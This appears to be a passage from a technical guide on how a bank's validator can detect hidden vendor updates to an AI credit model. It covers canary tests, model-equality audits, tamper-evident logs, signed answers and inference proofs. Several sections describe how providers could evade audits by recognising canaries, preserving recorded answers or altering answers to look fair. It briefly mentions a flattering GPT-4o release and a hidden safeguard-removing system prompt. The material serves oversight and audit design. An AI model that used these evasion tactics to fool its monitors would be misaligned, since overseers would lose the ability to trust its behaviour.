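1. At validation, the validator submits each application to the approved model several times and stores every answer, along with the date and settings. It needs repeats because the model may not answer the same application the same way each time.
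2. Later, the validator submits the same applications to the served model, with the same settings and through the same product that loan officers use.
3. The validator reduces the difference between the old and new answers to one number. This might be the change in the approval rate, the KL divergence or, for longer text, a count of the places where the wording differs.
4. The validator works out how large that number could be by chance if the model had not changed, and raises an alarm if the actual number is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

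A common way to do the last step is a permutation test. Suppose the approved model accepted a borderline application 18 times out of 20, and the served model accepts the same application 12 times out of 20. The validator pools all 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, records the difference in acceptances, and repeats this thousands of times. About 6% of the random splits differ by six or more acceptances, so a validator who allows a 5% false alarm rate would not raise an alarm, despite the apparent fall from 90% to 60%. With 40 answers from each model and the same two rates, less than 1% of random splits would show a gap this large.

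A whole canary set gives far more evidence than one application. The validator should combine the results into one number and test that once, because testing 200 applications separately at a 5% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms even if the model hadn't changed.

### Choosing and protecting the canaries

Some inputs reveal changes much better than others. An applicant with a perfect credit history will probably get a loan both before and after an update, but even a small change to the model can alter the decision on someone the approved model would accept about half the time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by searching for "border inputs", for which two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely next token, and tracking how the answers to them change. The test uses only the model's text, but it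 performed about as well as the best tests that also use the model's probabilities, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

The canary set also has to be varied, because an update can affect a narrow range of inputs. If the vendor added a filter that affected only applicants from certain postcodes, a set without those postcodes would miss it. Retraining, by contrast, tends to alter answers on many subjects at once. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama model on programming tasks, they could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs.

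The validator must keep the canaries secret, because a vendor that knew them could keep giving the stored answers to them while changing everything else. Secrecy is difficult because the vendor may log any question sent to its servers, so even recording the original answers can reveal the canaries. The safest solution is for the validator to record those answers on its own computers, using a copy of the approved model. If the vendor won't provide a copy, the validator can send the canaries from an ordinary customer account, mixed in with real applications.

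Each use gives the vendor another chance to spot a canary, so the validator should also rotate them. It has to record the approved model's answers to the full set during validation, because it can't query that model after the vendor has replaced it. With 10,000 stored applications, the validator could use 100 a night for more than three months without repeating any.

Finally, canaries should look like ordinary traffic. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple classifier to recognise common audit questions, such as asking a model who made it or telling it to pick a random number. The classifier caught 98% of them and mistook only 1% of real user requests for audit questions. A provider could use a similar classifier to send suspected audit questions to the approved model. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable. A DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new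 conversations. The bank can hide its canaries among the real applications it sends the vendor every day.

### Comparing a service with a known model

Researchers have mostly tested whether companies that sell access to a model serve the one they advertise. Much of this work builds on a test by Gao and colleagues, in which an auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the service's own earlier answers. The auditor then compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matches.

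If both sets of answers came from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as often as two answers from the same set. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers match in 14, and a reference answer matches a service answer in 10. The distance between the sets is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10), or 6. For identical models, it would be close to zero. The auditor then uses random splits, as with the loan applications, to see whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance.

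The changes in this experiment were watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection power of 77.4%. It also distinguished most pairs of different models every time, although its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

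In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, sold by nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint they tested failed, and one differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the companies, Fireworks AI and Together AI, had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.) The results do not show that anyone lied, since a company might have quantised the model openly or made a mistake in its settings.

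*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" answered mathematics and science questions differently from OpenAI's own versions. It also warns that passing the test does not prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions the auditor asked.

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt several times, which a provider might notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending 100 prompts from real conversations once each. The auditor's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. The auditor scores every answer by how predictable its wording is to that copy, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the copy's 100 answers. If the service runs the same model, the ranks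 should spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 in each tenth of the range. If it runs a different model, the ranks tend to bunch towards one end.

Zhu and colleagues set their test's false alarm rate at 5% and varied the share of queries that the altered model answered from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test detected a hidden system prompt designed to remove the model's safeguards 86% to 90% of the time. The detection rate was 39% to 64% for models stored at 4-bit precision, but only 5% to 13% at the more accurate 8-bit precision, barely above the false alarm rate. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. But it requires a copy of the model's weights, and they did not try it against a provider that knew how it worked.

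### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Even companies that serve the right model choose different levels of randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees, and may add their own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) presents a test that tolerates these differences. It is based on the idea that an honest setting makes all of a service's answers slightly more or less typical of the model, while secretly sending a tenth of requests to a cheaper model adds a few very untypical answers.

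The auditor sends 200 requests and gives each answer a score,

z = (S − H) / σ

Here S measures how surprising the answer is to the claimed model, H is how surprising the model would expect its own text to be, and σ is the standard deviation. The auditor adjusts one assumed temperature until the scores of all 200 answers balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Answers that still score above 3 count as outliers. To decide how many outliers to allow, the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and bases the limit on the one that produces the most. In one experiment the limit was seven, so eight outliers would have raised an alarm.

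The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest commercial endpoints. When a different model answered 10% of requests, detection power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither could detect a 10% substitution.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test almost never caught it, even when the older release answered a quarter of requests. This result matters most for hidden updates, because a vendor's updated credit model will usually resemble the old one more than it resembles a competitor's. Mei and colleagues also never replaced more than a quarter of the answers, whereas an update normally affects all of them. The temperature adjustment might mistake part of such a general shift for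 an honest change of settings.

### Long conversations

A switch partway through a conversation is also harder to detect, because models imitate the earlier turns. Tian studied resellers that let the genuine model answer the first four turns and then switched to a cheaper one. In separate conversations, a classifier recognised that DeepSeek's writing was not Claude Sonnet's 97% of the time, but after such a switch it did so only 72% of the time. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

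Long conversations also change how an honest model answers. Tian ran Gao and colleagues' test on nine models, comparing each model's replies in long conversations with its replies in new ones. The test wrongly rejected each model in at least 55% of runs. The auditor therefore needs reference answers that follow the same conversation. In Tian's own test, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the genuine model four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four replies. With four references and a 5% false alarm rate, a single turn can expose a substitute at most 25% of the time, so the auditor combines the ranks from several turns.

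On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of sessions with a substitute after four turns. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. Tian also used smaller models to study resellers that replaced a random subset of the later turns. After eight turns, the test caught about 35% of sessions when the reseller replaced a quarter of the turns, 78% when it replaced half, and all of them when it replaced every turn.

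| Test | What the auditor compares with | Queries to the service | False alarm rate | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trusted copy, or the service's earlier answers | About 250 | 5% by design | Median of 77% for quantisation and watermarks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trusted copy | 100 | 5% by design | 86–90% for a hidden system prompt, 5–13% for 8-bit quantisation |
| Mei and colleagues | Trusted copy under many settings | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases with 10% of answers replaced |
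| Tian | Genuine model, at the same time | 4 turns of a conversation | 5.6% | 81% with every audited turn replaced |

The detection figures are not directly comparable, because each team looked for different changes.

### When the provider changes its own model

These tests work best against a reseller, since the auditor can get the genuine model elsewhere. If the credit vendor replaces its model for every customer, the official service will also run the new version, and Tian's test would find no difference. The tests that need a trusted copy would work only if the vendor had given the validator the approved weights. Otherwise, the validator must rely on answers it stored earlier.

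Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, ran the closest real equivalent to such monitoring. They sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave its most likely first tokens, rather than reading whole answers. This requires grey-box access, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, provided at the time.

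In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It had more trouble detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 per model, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on the commercial endpoints of seven of the ten providers, or about one for every 14 months of monitoring an endpoint. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. No company confirmed what had happened, so some of the 37 may have been changes to hardware or software rather than new models. The monitoring found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it could have missed some because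 it used a strict threshold and examined only the first token.

### Why honest changes set off alarms

A model can give slightly different answers without any update. Services process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect how the computer rounds its calculations. The service may also send two identical requests to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's output probabilities fluctuate for two weeks while they sent it the same one-letter prompt. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, their test raised a false alarm 6% to 9% of the time, and Gao and colleagues' test did so 8% to 14% of the time. Both tests had a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

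Formatting can matter even more. Gao and colleagues' test flagged one Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, and when they put it back, the rate fell to 21%. Settings that discourage repetition have a similar effect. Without these settings in its list of honest configurations, *API-TAIL* would have flagged one developer's own service in 27% of audits.

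One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the same test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues treated this provider as a special case because they were looking for substituted models. But a validator checking the bank's credit model would want to know about a new system prompt, since it can change who gets a loan. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which changes to tolerate.

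Reference answers from a different day can also cause false alarms. When Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies under test, the test wrongly rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. That is a small sample, but a bank's gap could be much longer, since it might compare new answers with canary answers it recorded months earlier. The validator can reduce the problem by running the canaries every night from the day of approval, while it still has good reason to believe the model is unchanged. After a few weeks it will know how much the answers normally vary. It can also ask the vendor to announce hardware and settings changes, and after each change use its own copy of the approved model to record new reference answers. If it used the vendor's service instead, the new answers could come from a model updated that same day.

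### False alarms in a nightly test

False alarms add up quickly in a test that runs every night. With a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged model would set off about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1%, it would set off about one every three years. A regulator that monitored 50 models would still get about 18 a year at 0.1%, and over 900 at 5%.

Suppose the vendor makes two hidden updates a year, and the test raises one correct alarm for each. With 18 false alarms, only one alarm in ten is real. The bank's staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and the vendor could plausibly dismiss a real one as another mistake. At the 0.1% rate, about five in six alarms would be real.

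A stricter test is less likely to detect an update on any given night, but this matters less if the update stays in place, because the validator gets many chances to catch it. If the test has a 20% chance of detecting the update each night, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, after ten nights and over 99% after thirty. If the update lasts only four nights, the chance is 59%. Some updates are that brief, and the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for less than a week. The calculation also assumes that each night's result is independent. If no application in the canary set uses the part of the model that changed, repeating the test won't help.

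The validator can also run a cheap test every night at a 5% false alarm rate and, whenever it raises an alarm, immediately repeat it with new canaries. Both tests would raise a false alarm on only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of nights, which is about once a year. If each test would catch an update 80% of the time, both would catch it 64% of the time. False alarms would require an extra test about every 20 nights.

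### When the provider keeps its recorded answers

The calculations so far assume that the provider treats test questions like any others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that changes its model after an audit but preserves its answers to the audit questions. In the paper's formal game, the provider first tells the auditor what type of model it uses, and the auditor then asks its questions and records the answers. The provider may then switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers, so the auditor will learn nothing new by repeating its questions.

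Godinot and colleagues ask how far the new model could depart from the old one on a measure of fairness, the difference in approval rates between two groups. Suppose the bank has 1,000 self-employed applicants and 1,000 with salaries. The auditor tests 100 from each group, and the model approves 80 of each. After the audit, the vendor could approve all the other self-employed applicants and refuse all the other salaried ones. The approval rates would be 98% and 8%, a gap of 90 points in favour of the self-employed. It could also do the opposite, so the possible range is 180 points. In general, the range for a model that can produce any pattern of answers is

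2 − (a + b)

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has tested. Here that is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1), or 1.8. To reduce the range to 20 points, the auditor would have to test 90% of each group.

The formula depends only on how many applicants the auditor tests from each group, not on which ones. Godinot and colleagues therefore prove that, for such a flexible model, no way of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. The auditor can't use the answer about one applicant to predict the answer about another. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar limit for more realistic models that can memorise the audit answers and still perform well elsewhere.

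These are worst cases, and no lender would refuse nearly everyone with a salary. Godinot and colleagues also tested four kinds of model on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. More flexible models generally left more room for manipulation. In most cases, a provider that picked the settings hardest to audit lost less than 1% in accuracy. But the settings that gave the best predictions often left little room for manipulation, so many honest providers would be easy to audit. None of the models was a language model, but large language models are flexible enough for the concern to apply. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

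A rotating canary set makes this strategy harder, because the vendor has to know which answers to keep. If the validator recorded 10,000 answers on its own computers, the vendor would have no list of them. If it recorded them through a customer account, the vendor might have to preserve its answers to everything that customer had ever asked.

### When the provider recognises the audit

A provider may also use one model for its customers and give the auditor different answers. Auditors have to announce many audits in advance, which makes this easier. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider that sees all the audit questions together, knows what they are for, and changes as few answers as possible to make its model look fair. The paper also examines whether an auditor can expose this using prior knowledge of the task.

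If the provider also has that knowledge, the auditor gains nothing, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the provider can then always find answers that look both fair and plausible. For example, if an auditor uses a public dataset to decide what a reasonable model would say, the provider can copy its answers from the same dataset.

A private dataset with known correct answers is more useful, because a provider that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past cases, half from salaried applicants and half from self-employed ones. The provider's model gets 100 cases wrong, and approves 70% of salaried applicants but only 50% of the self-employed. To hide the 20-point gap, the provider must turn 100 refusals of self-employed applicants into approvals. If 90 of those refusals were correct, the changes add 90 errors and remove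 10, for a total of 180. An auditor who expects no more than 150 errors from an honest provider's model would become suspicious. But if the gap were only 10 points, the provider could hide it with 50 changes. In the same proportion, these would bring the total to only 140 errors, which would pass.

The auditor can calculate its chance of detecting a hidden update in advance. It depends on the number of questions, how many errors an honest model might make, and how unequally the correct answers treat the two groups. If the correct answers treat both groups equally, the chance is zero, because making the model look fair also moves its answers closer to the correct ones.

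In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. In one of the four cases they show, recognising whether someone was smiling, the provider could eventually hide no unfairness. In the other three, it could still hide some after 5,000 questions, because even models from honest providers made so many errors that the auditor had to tolerate them.

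A bank would find it hard to build such a dataset, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it has the approved model's own answers, which are better for detecting updates. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe unmanipulated answers from the original model as the ideal reference, though they consider it unrealistic for most auditors. A canary set comes close to this ideal, provided the validator recorded it without the vendor's knowledge.

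Canaries still fail if the vendor recognises them and sends them to the approved model. The validator's best check is then to compare decisions on canaries with decisions on real applicants. If the model approves 90% of self-employed canaries but only 80% of real applicants with similar incomes and debts, the vendor may be treating the canaries differently. The two groups might also differ in ways the validator has not noticed, so it should match them closely. The auditor should also keep its method of scoring replies private. In Tian's experiments, detection fell from 90% to 78% when the reseller knew the scoring method and chose its replies accordingly.

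### What a positive result proves

A positive result is good evidence that something changed the model's answers to the tested questions between two dates, but it doesn't identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. *You've Changed* (2025) presents another way to detect changes from a model's text, but it also cannot explain why an application behaves differently. The validator can narrow the possibilities by testing the vendor's API and the loan officers' product separately. If only the product has changed, the cause is more likely to be a filter or system prompt than the weights.

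The result also doesn't show that the vendor had to report the change, because a test with enough queries can detect differences that hardly matter. If the validator collected 100,000 answers before and after an update, it could reliably detect a fall in approvals from 90% to 89.5%, which few rules would count as material. The validator should therefore report the size of the change and which applicants it affects, as well as that the test found one. A pass is also limited evidence, because every scheme has a detection floor, the size below which it cannot detect a change.

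Answers alone can't show whether anyone meant to hide the change. The validator should save the answers with their times, repeat the test with unused canaries, then ask the vendor which version was in use on the night of the first alarm. If the records behind the vendor's reply are unreliable, the reply is too.

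## What can logs and hardware records prove?

A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody has changed an entry since the validator received its fingerprint, but not that the provider entered every update or that the model in the log is the one answering customers. Signed answers, cryptographic proofs and attested hardware can tie a particular answer to a recorded version, but each requires the auditor to trust something else, such as the holder of a signing key or the maker of a chip. Attested hardware slows a service by roughly 3% to 15%, while the leading proof system for a large model with secret weights needs about 70 times as much computing as generating the answer.

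### Building a hash chain

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short code that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, any change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The validator can therefore hold a model's fingerprint without learning its weights.

A *hash chain* links fingerprints so that each depends on the one before. After each update to the bank's credit model, the vendor would add an entry in three steps:

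1. The vendor fingerprints the new weights.
2. It joins this fingerprint to the previous entry's fingerprint and to a fingerprint of the loans it has just trained on, then fingerprints the combination.
3. It deposits the result with the validator, along with the time.

In symbols, entry t is

h(t) = Hash( Hash(W(t)) ‖ h(t−1) ‖ Hash(B(t)) )

where W(t) stands for the weights, B(t) for the batch of loans, and ‖ for joining end to end. Nagaraj puts the weights into the formula directly instead of fingerprinting them first, but the chain works the same way. It starts with the fingerprint of the validated version.

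Suppose that in May the vendor wants to hide that its February training data included applicants' postcodes. If it edits the February entry, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so do the fingerprints of all later entries. The fingerprints in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Fingerprint the validator holds | Fingerprint after the edit |
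|---|---|---|
| January (validated version) | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| February | 90c7 | 17d8 |
| March | b23e | e94b |
| April | 6a05 | 2c71 |

The validator needs only April's fingerprint to notice the edit, because the rewritten history no longer produces 6a05. In Nagaraj's simulation of a chain of ten updates, adding 0.01 to the weights at the third step changed all eight fingerprints from that step on.

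This works only if the validator receives each fingerprint promptly. If the vendor kept the only copy, it could edit February's records, recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a valid chain. If it sent fingerprints to the validator only once a quarter, it could do the same with any entry made since the last delivery.

An auditor also can't turn a fingerprint back into a model. To find out how February's version treated applicants, the auditor needs the weights, so the vendor has to keep them. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. At Cursor's pace, a vendor would save about 430 versions a quarter, or about 28 terabytes, which a company of Cursor's size can afford. If a model changes with each batch of data, keeping every version would be impractical, and the vendor would have to choose which ones to save.

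### What the chain leaves out

The chain protects only what the vendor records in it. Suppose the vendor retrains the credit model on 3 March and puts the new version into service without recording it. April's entry follows directly from February's, every fingerprint matches, and the validator has no sign that a version is missing. The vendor could also record the approved weights while using different ones to process applications.

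If a rule required vendors to log a fingerprint every day, even when nothing had changed, a missing entry would itself be a breach. A vendor could still hide an update, but only by entering a false fingerprint. That would be better evidence of deliberate concealment than a missing entry, because the vendor couldn't plausibly claim that it forgot.

Each entry should also cover the system prompt, filters, routing rules and tools, not just the weights.

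Finally, a fingerprint doesn't show how much a model has changed. A tiny adjustment to one weight alters it as thoroughly as a complete retraining does. The vendor also has to record the size of each change for the log to help the validator decide which updates deserve attention.

### Measuring change in answers instead of weights

The simplest measure of an update would be the distance between the old weights and the new ones, which the vendor can calculate without running the model. But updates that move the weights the same distance can have very different effects on the model's decisions. A model that decides between "approve" and "refuse" typically gives each a score and compares them. Scores of 2.2 and 0 produce a 90% chance of approval, and so do scores of 102.2 and 100. An update that raised both scores by 100 would move the weights a long way without changing the chance of approval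 for any applicant.

Nagaraj tested less extreme cases on a simple classifier with 24 parameters, using 80 fixed inputs, and compared two changes that moved the weights the same distance. One was in the direction that raised the model's error fastest, and the other was at right angles to it. At every distance tested, the first change altered the answers 2.28 to 2.39 times as much as the second, measured by KL divergence. The ratio would differ for another model, but a validator who looked only at distance would have treated the two changes as equal.

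### Logging when behaviour has moved

A log also needs a rule for when to make an entry. Fixed intervals work poorly for models that update themselves. Weekly entries could miss a change that was made and reversed within days, like OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, and if the model stopped learning, they would fill the log without recording any change.

Nagaraj proposes adding a log entry each time the model's behaviour has changed by a set amount. After each training step, the vendor's software would compare the model's answers with those from the step before, on inputs that the vendor and validator agreed on at validation. It would add up these differences, measured as KL divergences, and write an entry when the total since the last entry passed a limit. With a limit of 0.02 nats, a model that changed by 0.006 nats a day would trigger an entry every four days. At 0.03 nats a day, it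 would trigger one every day.

In a simulation of 500 training steps, a frozen model produced no entries, a slowly learning one produced 29, and a fast one 128. The average gap between entries was 16.9 steps for the slow model and 3.9 for the fast one. If a model that normally produces an entry every 17 steps goes 200 steps without one, the validator can infer that either the model has almost stopped learning or the vendor has stopped reporting.

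However, a vendor that sends nothing may have a frozen model, or it may have dishonestly switched off its reporting. The vendor also calculates the divergence itself, on inputs it knows, so the validator still needs secret canaries to test the reported numbers.

Providers also have little reason to save space on fingerprints, since 430 of them, at 32 bytes each, take up less than 14 kilobytes. A provider that releases separate versions, as Cursor does, could deposit a fingerprint for every version and reserve more expensive records, such as full test results and archived weights, for when the model's behaviour has changed.

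### An alarm for changes that add up

A limit on each daily change would miss a series of moderate ones. Statisticians deal with this problem using a *cumulative sum*, which adds up only the part of each change that exceeds a normal allowance:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + d(t) − k)

Here d(t) is the KL divergence between yesterday's answers and today's, and k is the allowance for ordinary learning. The sum C(t) starts at zero and never falls below it, so low values in a quiet month can't offset a later change and hide it. The validator raises an alarm when C(t) reaches a threshold.

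Suppose the allowance is 0.01 nats and the threshold is 0.05 nats. If the credit model changes by 0.02 nats a day, the sum grows by 0.01 nats a day and reaches the threshold on day five. If it changes by 0.0099 nats a day, the sum stays at zero forever.

Those small changes can add up to a large one. In this example, the approval rate for a group of applicants starts at an approved level of 90% and falls by four percentage points a day.

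| Day | Approval rate | Divergence from the day before | C(t) | Divergence from the validated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.0073 | 0 | 0.0073 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.0058 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.0049 | 0 | 0.0499 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.0043 | 0 | 0.0806 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.1163 |

By day five, the model refuses three times as many of these applicants as the approved version did, but the cumulative sum has not changed. Comparing the model directly with the approved version, using the same threshold of 0.05, would raise an alarm on day four.

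Dropping the allowance wouldn't solve the problem. Splitting a move into small steps lowers the total divergence, so the five daily divergences add up to only 0.026 nats.

The cumulative sum can also raise an alarm about a model that has returned to its approved behaviour. If approvals fell from 90% to 80% one day and returned to 90% the next, the sum would reach 0.061, which is above the threshold. The validator may still want to know about such a swing, but only the direct comparison would show that the model had changed back.

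In Nagaraj's simulation, a hidden drift of one of three sizes began at step 50. The alarm went off 7 steps later for the smallest drift, 1 step later for the middle one, and immediately for the largest. It raised no false alarms in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps each. These good results are limited to the classifier with 24 parameters and to drifts large enough to exceed the allowance. Nagaraj acknowledges that the simulated owner followed a script instead of looking for the best way around the alarm, and that stronger strategies may exist.

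Nagaraj set k so that 95% of honest changes fell below it. If the vendor's training is unusually erratic while the validator is choosing k, the allowance will be too generous afterwards. The validator should therefore calibrate k while it can observe the training, and recheck it from time to time.

### Signed answers

None of the records so far shows which model answered a particular applicant. Nagaraj proposes attaching a digital signature to every answer:

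Signature = Sign( answer ‖ h(t) ‖ t )

The signed message combines the answer with the latest fingerprint in the chain and the time. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing takes so little computation that the bank could ask for a signature on every loan decision.

A signature commits the vendor to a claim that the validator can later test. Suppose the bank has three signed refusals naming version 12, and the validator finds that version 12 approves each of those applications 97% of the time. The chance that version 12 would refuse all three is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. The vendor would struggle to explain this, because it can no longer say that a different version was in use.

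The formula leaves out the application. If the vendor changed the applicant's details or added a line to the system prompt before the model received them, the signature on the refusal would still be valid. It would be safer to sign the complete input too, including any hidden instructions, or a fingerprint of those instructions if the vendor wants to keep them secret.

If the vendor holds the signing key, a signature doesn't show that the named version produced the answer. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. For stronger evidence, the validator has to check the computation itself or move the key out of the vendor's reach.

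### Re-running a sample of answers

If the validator has a copy of the declared weights, it can fingerprint the copy to check that it matches the log, then rerun some of the bank's applications and compare the results. Unlike the tests that use only the model's answers, this check also uses evidence that the vendor supplies with each answer.

Even an honest provider's results won't exactly match a validator's, since different processors round numbers differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) handles this by having the provider save a compact record of the largest values in the model's final internal layer as the model writes. The validator runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the values agree within a tolerance. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 2.6 kilobytes for a 320-token explanation of a refusal. Checking an answer is much faster than writing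 it because the validator's copy can process all the text at once. Ong et al. report no false positives or false negatives in their experiments.

*DiFR* (2025) presents another approach, which uses the random choices a model makes as it writes. If the provider and the validator start from the same *seed*, the number that determines those choices, their models should pick nearly the same tokens. According to Song, *DiFR* distinguishes models stored at 4-bit precision from the originals with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen altered case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. Light retraining might leave a fainter trace than a drop to 4-bit precision.

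The validator only needs to check a random sample of decisions. If a hidden update changes one decision in ten and the validator re-runs 50 at random, the chance that at least one comes out differently is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. However, the bank must fix the seed in advance, because a vendor that could choose it afterwards could look for one that makes the approved model give the answer the bank received.

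Re-running requires the weights, the full prompt and sometimes the seed, and Song notes that customers of a closed model never have these. But a bank's validator can make access a condition of the contract. If the vendor agrees, re-running is likely to be the cheapest reliable check.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A vendor that won't share its model's weights could still prove that those weights produced a given answer. It would first publish a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties the vendor to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, it would then produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file that lets the validator check that the committed weights gave this answer to this input, without learning anything else about the weights. If the system is sound, making a false proof that passes this check would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

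Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to produce. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days if each token were proved separately. Newer systems prove many tokens together. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

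Two other systems appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one for models whose weights are already public. Song's FlashProve-Next produces proofs for random samples of the computation behind an answer.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
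| What one proof covers | By default, one token following up to 1,024 tokens of text | Every token of an answer | Random samples of the computation and tokens |
| Computing compared with serving | About 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Size of proof | 19 megabytes | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens | 8 megabytes |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
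| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No | Yes, by design |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because each team measured its serving costs differently.

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A bank that handled 2,000 applications of that length a day could prove every decision for $128 a day, or a random 5% of them for $6.40. At the same price, proofs for all of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests would cost more than $25 million a day. Those requests are probably much shorter, but even at a hundredth of the price, the daily bill would be over $250,000.

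Each model update also requires a new commitment, which takes time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. A provider that released a new version every five hours would spend 13% of each cycle making the commitment. If the model changed after every batch, each commitment would be out of date long before it was ready.

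### What a valid proof leaves open

The proofs cover an exact calculation with whole numbers, while providers normally serve models using approximate decimal arithmetic. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version that behaves slightly differently. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the ordinary version in 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A vendor using such a system would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to be meaningful, and the bank's validator might well treat the switch as an update that needs review.

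Song avoids this by leaving the ordinary model in place and allowing each sampled calculation a small rounding error, but the guarantee is looser. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch cruder cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Even then, the provider could turn an approval into a refusal by changing a few words. The commitment also covers hidden system prompts, so the provider could not quietly replace them.

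FlashProve's default proof also covers only one token, which it assumes to be the model's most likely choice. An optional setting checks every token in the answer, but against a looser standard. According to Solberg, neither setting checks random choices, and an answer that the provider cut short would pass as a shorter answer. A proof of one token may be enough for a bank whose credit model replies "approve" or "refuse", but a proof of a written explanation would have to cover more tokens.

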